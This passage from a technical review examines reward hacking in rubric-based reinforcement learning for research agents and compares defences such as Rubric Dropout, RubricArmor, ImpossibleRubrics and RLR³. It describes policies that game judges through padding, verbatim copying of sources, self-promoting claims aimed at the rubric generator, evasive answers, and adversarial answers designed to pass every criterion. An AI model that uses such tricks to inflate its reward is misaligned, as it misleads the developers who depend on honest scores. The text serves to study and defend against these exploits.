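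The policy's writing could also influence the generator. The generator reads the rollouts before it decides which ones are better, so claims in a report that it is thorough, or in the reasoning that a source is authoritative, might affect the criteria the generator writes. This is an inference, though the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon measured is some evidence that judges can be influenced this way.

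One precaution would be to give the generator the answers and raw search results without the policy's reasoning. Another would be to run one independent search per question each time it comes up. If each of the 256 rollouts in a step makes three searches, the 32 independent searches would add about 4 percent to the total. They would sometimes find the transit agency's figure when the rollouts had found only the blog's.

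### Revisions that penalize good answers

A rubric generator with accurate sources can still reward the wrong differences between reports. Suppose five bus reports give a single figure for lost winter range, while three explain that the trials disagree too much for one figure to be reliable. A generator biased toward definite answers might reward giving a specific number, and the three more careful reports would lose a point. It might also reward naming a particular manufacturer, which distinguishes the reports but doesn't help the city.

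Li and colleagues criticize both Online Rubrics and RLER, saying that comparisons between arbitrary rollouts pick up incidental differences. They did not run RLER, so their criticism of it is an inference. They measured mistaken accusations in an audit of CARE's judge without a reference answer, but the audit used chatbot prompts.

Model-written rubrics also have many flaws before revision. Qi and colleagues' taxonomy lists eight types, and the next table gives the share of rubrics with each. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics.

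| Flaw | What is wrong | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles requirements so that judges cannot score them consistently | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without supplying the facts | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong goal or demands something nobody asked for | 63.2% | 20.0% |
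| Missing criteria | Omits a requirement of the request | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | Scores the same merit or fault more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Allows a top score without a better answer | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The human experts, however, wrote far more rubrics that were misaligned or too rigid, the flaw most likely to lower a legitimate answer's score. The difference in hackable rubrics is based on about four cases and could be due to chance.

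OpenRubrics, one of the model-written collections, came from contrasting a preferred answer with a rejected one, which resembles how RLER's generator works. DR Tulu's own instructions also contain a sample positive criterion that seems subjective by this standard. It describes an answer that handles edge cases in a way "demonstrating thorough problem understanding", but doesn't specify what would demonstrate it.

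These flaws seem to affect judging somewhat, though the measured link is weak. In the two collections with human preferences, rubrics that led the judge to disagree with people had 3.66 flaws on average, and the others had 3.15. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of flaws accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in agreement.

Other studies found larger effects. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. It got 55.6 percent right without a rubric and 42.9 percent with rubrics that a model had generated naively. *RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written criteria with human ones and finds that the models write more criteria of little importance, with 17.9 percent at the lowest level of necessity. In one case, the task could not be done as requested. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this,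 while the model's rubric checked for things like particular software libraries. An honest answer would have done badly under the model's rubric, like the three careful bus reports.

Having a language model review the finished rubric may not catch every flaw. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to label rubrics with the eight flaws. Both did well at identifying subjective wording, but neither correctly identified any hackable rubrics, even by majority vote over five attempts. There were few such rubrics, and the models were not shown any answers that exploited them. RLER's generator has an easier task in that respect, because it reads the policy's actual answers.

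*Rubric Armor*, like MetaRubric, tests a revision before accepting it. Yang and colleagues require that the revised rubric lower the score of the answer that exposed the problem, and that a separate model confirm that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. RLER has no such test. It adds up to 160 criteria per step, so reviewing each one once would add about 6 percent to the number of judge calls, although a capable reviewer would probably cost more per call.

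### A training score on a moving scale

As the worked example showed, new criteria can lower the training score of unchanged reports. The selection rule distorts the score more systematically. It keeps active criteria that some rollouts in the group meet and others fail, so the policy's score on the remaining criteria tends to stay near one half, whether the reports are poor or excellent. If the policy improves until every rollout meets a criterion, the program drops it and the generator may add a harder one.

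When the rubric changes during training, a flat reward curve can hide progress, and a rising one may reflect easier criteria, as may have happened in DR Tulu's comparison of starting points. Scoring only the criteria that stay the same gives a fixed scale, but the score still depends on the training judge and on criteria the policy was trained to meet.

A *frozen test set*, with questions and rubrics that the policy never trains on and that stay the same for every checkpoint, would give a more reliable measure of progress. If the training judge's score on this set rises, the policy is getting better at satisfying that judge on new questions. A reference judge can then score the same answers by the same rubrics to show whether they deserve the training judge's scores.

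Fan and Yoon's experiments with fixed rubrics show why the second judge is needed. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policies on separate questions, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. The unanimity rule is strict, but it applied at every checkpoint, so it is unlikely to explain the decline.

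A reference judge that uses the same rubric still cannot detect faults that the rubric omits. *Rubric Dropout* therefore measures hacking against a quality signal that is independent of both the training judge and the rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the trained and untrained models without a rubric for the same purpose. This comparison could also reveal an exploit that all eight rollouts share, because it includes a model outside the group. To detect copied text, the panel would also need the search results. If the untrained model already copied, the comparison would need to use another system.

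The tests add a modest cost if they are not too frequent. If a developer had tested DR Tulu every 100 steps on 200 frozen questions with ten criteria each, the 40 tests would have required 8,000 reports and 80,000 calls to each judge. Training produced about a million rollouts and, at ten criteria per question, would have needed about ten million rubric calls. If a call to the reference judge cost twenty times as much as one to the training judge, the reference judge would add about 16 percent to the cost of rubric judging. A panel of three such judges would add about 47 percent.

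Even a frozen test set is not completely fixed for a research agent, because the agent searches the live web, where results change from week to week. A developer could remove most of this drift by saving checkpoints and rerunning several in the same week, but the results would come too late to stop a run that had gone wrong. Testing against a stored collection of documents would avoid the delay, but the setting would be simpler than the one the agent trains in.

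## Protecting a rubric without revising it during training

Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit without revising it during training. Of three methods from 2026, one hides random parts of the rubric, another repairs the rubric before training, and the third assigns as much of the scoring as possible to ordinary programs. None of the three teams tested its method on a research agent, so any benefit for long reports is inferred.

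### Hiding random criteria

*Rubric Dropout*, a paper mainly from Scale AI, argues that a fixed criterion is easy to exploit because a policy can earn reward from it at every training step. If the rubrics for thousands of questions all give credit for a well-organized answer, the policy can open every answer with a bulleted summary and earn that credit every time.

Their program therefore leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. It drops the same criteria for every rollout of a question, because answers graded on different criteria would not be comparable in GRPO. The judge still scores the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

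The four bus reports from the first section show the effect. These are their GRPO advantages under the full rubric and with one criterion hidden:

| Rollout | Full rubric | Without winter range | Without advertised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.17 | +0.23 | +0.45 |
| B | +1.52 | +1.15 | +1.34 |
| C | −0.51 | +0.23 | −1.34 |
| D | −1.18 | −1.61 | −0.45 |

B comes first whichever criterion the program hides, because it does well on all of them. D presents a manufacturer's range as a measured one, and it avoids most of its penalty whenever the program hides the criterion that covers this error. Dropout therefore weakens useful criteria as well as exploitable ones.

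Let *u* be a rollout's lead over its group's average in rubric points, and *δ* its lead on one criterion. If the program hides each criterion independently with probability *f*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, and GRPO cancels that shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for leads that depend on one criterion. Suppose two reports are each three points ahead, one because of a single criterion and the other because of three criteria worth a point each. With *f* at 0.5, the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in eight. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same reasoning suggests that padding would keep its lead under dropout if it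 won undeserved credit on nearly every criterion.

### Measuring with two judges

To see whether dropout helps, the team tested the policy every 20 steps on questions and rubrics that it had not trained on. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the same answers. The team tracked the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge credited. They also tracked the training score on the full rubric, to check that a remedy had not merely slowed learning. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for tests but not for training.

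The team looks for the point where the two judges' scores start to diverge, and does not interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter. A constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. The team acknowledges that the test would still mislead if the stronger judge's errors changed as the policy's writing changed.

They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, and separately trained it on science questions and tested it on ResearchQA. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on the medical test peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 by step 600. The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. Its "wrongly credited" rows cover criteria that only the training judge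 credited.

| | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical: gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Medical: wrongly credited | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Science: stronger judge's score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: gap between judges | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Science: wrongly credited | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On the science test, the policy trained with half the criteria hidden fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who can run the stronger judge would do better to stop early, since the policy without dropout scored 67.5 near step 200, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

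The medical gains may also be partly due to chance. The team trained most configurations once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50 percent dropout twice on the medical questions. The first run averaged 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, and the second averaged 23.1, slightly below it. The science gain with the 8-billion-parameter policy is more convincing because it is larger than the gap between those two runs.

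Hiding too many criteria also lowers scores. With 60 percent hidden, the medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, even though the medical rubrics average about 30 criteria. Zhu and colleagues' rubrics for research questions average seven, so hiding half would leave three or four. The best dropout rate for research rubrics may therefore be lower.

Many of the 30 criteria repeat each other. One rubric, on the age at which children dislocate an elbow ligament, has three criteria about the injury becoming rare in older children, including one that requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If a program independently hides each of two duplicates half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. It raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects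 and three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy, where comparing only the first run of each kind would put block dropout 1.1 points behind.

POW3R, an earlier method, gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts' scores vary most, and RLER's pruning rule also favours such criteria. On the medical test, POW3R averaged 27.0, below training with an unmodified rubric (28.2), and it had the highest share of wrongly credited criteria (42.2 percent). The team suggests that a wide spread in scores can be a sign that the policy is learning to game a criterion. This is only suggestive evidence about RLER, because POW3R reweights a fixed rubric while RLER keeps adding criteria, and the result comes from one run of a simplified version of POW3R.

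### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. RubricArmor, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, looks for missing and vague criteria before training starts. For each question it works as follows:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. An *attacker* reads the question and the rubric, then writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. It also describes the answer's defect.
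3. The judge marks the answer. The attack counts only if it passes every criterion.
4. A *quality judge*, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch this defect and similar ones, and the program accepts the change if it passes the checks described in the previous section.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. For the criterion on the lifetime costs of buses, an attacker might write an answer that compares twelve years of costs for electric buses with eight years for diesel. A judge could give it full credit because it includes chargers. The repaired criterion would require the same period for both.

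Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality using pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They calculated how often the rubric scored the better answer higher, counting ties as half. The table gives the average over nine sets of questions.

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1 |
| Repaired from defects that the attacker only describes | 71.7 |
| Repaired from answers written without deliberate defects | 72.8 |
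| Zhang and colleagues' method, which compares strong answers | 74.0 |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric barely helped, and on one set of chat questions it lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 69.1. Most of the improvement required a concrete bad answer. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. The gain also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 73.6 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4 to 86.3 with the stronger GLM-5.1.

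Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 chatbot questions. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9 before training, 30.2 with directly written rubrics, 31.9 with Zhang and colleagues' method and 33.6 with RubricArmor.

These results show that the repaired rubrics are better, but they are weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking. Training made three passes through 2,000 questions in batches of 128, which is about 47 updates. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, quality began to fall only after about 200 updates, so hacking may not have had time to develop here.

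Yang and colleagues argue that methods such as Online Rubrics adapt only to behaviour that the policy has already produced, and that they tie rubric writing to the training loop. The first point also applies to RLER, although the delay can be short because RLER applies a new criterion to the rollouts that prompted it. Repairing the rubric before training matters more for an exploit that all eight rollouts eventually share, because the repair can add a persistent criterion against it from the start.

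An attacker can expose only the weaknesses it tests. RubricArmor's attacker and quality judge do not see search results, so they are unlikely to find that a policy can earn marks for citations by copying its sources. The policy may also learn behaviors late in training that no attacker tried.

### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

Research questions often ask for more certainty than the evidence allows, and a rubric can then penalize the honest answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 tasks, each of which provides a small set of documents and requires a conclusion that they cannot support. Each task has a *certificate* that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it must not make. The rubric generator sees the question and the documents but not the certificate.

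One task asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gives 20 of 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials means no effect, and 15 for not hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and a smaller Claude model graded both that answer and the honest answer. A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a separate role, finds that the designed answer violates the certificate. On 150 of the tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8 percent for those written by Opus 5 to 26 percent for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed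 on them, it ranged from 36 to 98 percent. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks.

Adding an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 67 to 49 percent on the hard tasks. The reductions for two other generators were smaller and could be due to chance. Luck also played a large part. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, they led to mixed verdicts on 27 of the 45 tasks. A developer might therefore benefit from generating several rubrics for each question and attacking them all before choosing one.

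The exact rates are unreliable because they depend heavily on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same rubrics, answers and scores, the exploited share was 33 percent with Opus 5, 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also did not train a policy, so the results show what a strong attacker can find, not what a small policy would learn.

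The setting still resembles the first stage of DR Tulu, whose generator also writes criteria from a question and a set of documents. If that generator wrote a faulty criterion of this kind, revision could never remove it, because criteria from the first stage are persistent.

### Replacing the judge with a program

Dropout and RubricArmor leave the training judge in place. RLR³, a Huawei method developed for questions about images, uses a judge only where a program cannot do the marking (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*).

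If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as a date or a number, a language model called the *extractor* copies that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the extractor does not receive. For other criteria, a language model judges the text against a written reference. Neither model receives the image, because a model that can work out the solution may credit an answer that never states it.

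In one example, the question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer is the boiler. An evasive response refers to a "main heat exchange vessel" without naming the boiler. A judge gave the response full credit, reasoning that the description fits a boiler. The extractor found no name to copy, so the program gave it zero.

RLR³ also treats serious failures separately from the ordinary score. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is

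$$r=m_{\text{content}}\;m_{\text{format}}\sum_k w_k\,\tilde s_k$$

Here *s̃* is the score on a criterion after the program has stretched small differences within the group. The first multiplier is zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The second is zero for violations such as endless repetition or mixed languages. An answer therefore cannot make up for a critical failure by scoring well on minor criteria.

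The stretching can make this rule too harsh. If every answer in a group passes a criterion with raw scores from 0.90 to 0.98, the lowest score becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met. An answer that scores lowest on two such essential criteria would get no reward, although it was nearly perfect on both.

To test the scoring, Yu and colleagues collected 1,000 ordinary answers and wrote 1,000 adversarial ones, which are faulty but use tricks such as elaborate jargon or mathematics that never reaches a result. They then counted how often the adversarial answers earned undeserved credit.

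| Scoring set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLR³ scoring | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Model sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Model sees the correct value | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The four set-ups are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers and differ mainly on the faulty ones, so a developer who tested only ordinary answers would see no reason to prefer the full version. Even the full version gave undeserved credit for 18 percent of the adversarial criteria, so the checks reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it.

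Yu and colleagues ran these ablations on scoring, not training, and did not test the two multipliers separately. In training, they compared RLR³ with a reward for the final answer alone. The starting model averaged 73.5 over 15 image benchmarks. After training on each of three datasets, the averages were 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR³. They did not train with an ordinary rubric and judge, so RLR³'s advantage could come simply from having a rubric. They also chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates all of these averages.

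### How the three compare with revision

| | Judge errors | Missing criteria | Unforeseen behaviour | Extra cost | Tested on a research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Weakens exploits that depend on a few criteria | No | Only if it depends on a few criteria | None | No |
| RubricArmor | Clearer wording removes some | Yes, if an attack exposes them | Only what an attacker invents | Many model calls per question, once | No |
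| RLR³ | Removes many where a program can check | No | Only the violations listed in advance | Writing the checks and training a scoring model | No |
| RLER | Can add a criterion to offset one | Yes, if some rollouts meet them | Yes, if some rollouts avoid it | A generator call and extra judging at every visit | Yes |

Only RLER responds to what the policy does during training, which is its main advantage, but it needs a long GPT-4.1 call every time training visits a question. Repairing the rubrics beforehand would be cheaper. With ten criteria judged in separate calls and one attempt per attack, a full round of RubricArmor takes about 24 calls. Seven rounds for each of DR Tulu's 9,000 questions would take at most 1.5 million calls, about 15 percent of the roughly ten million rubric calls in training.

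RLR³'s approach is well suited to penalizing verbatim copying, which RLER handles badly. A program with access to the search results could measure what share of a report's sentences repeat a snippet word for word. This would also help when all eight rollouts copy, since a report that copies 60 percent of its sentences would still score better than one that copies 90 percent.

The methods could also be combined. Attacks could improve the persistent criteria before training, and RLER could then add active criteria for weaknesses the attacks did not expose. Dropout would work best if applied only to the persistent criteria, because hiding a new active criterion the first time it applies would delay its effect until the question came up again.

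None of these papers tests such a combination or compares its method with RLER. *Rubric Dropout* tests only one competing method, POW3R. Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to dropout and to revision during training, but they do not test it with either. Dropout would be the easiest method to try on DR Tulu, because it changes one line of the reward function and the training code is public.
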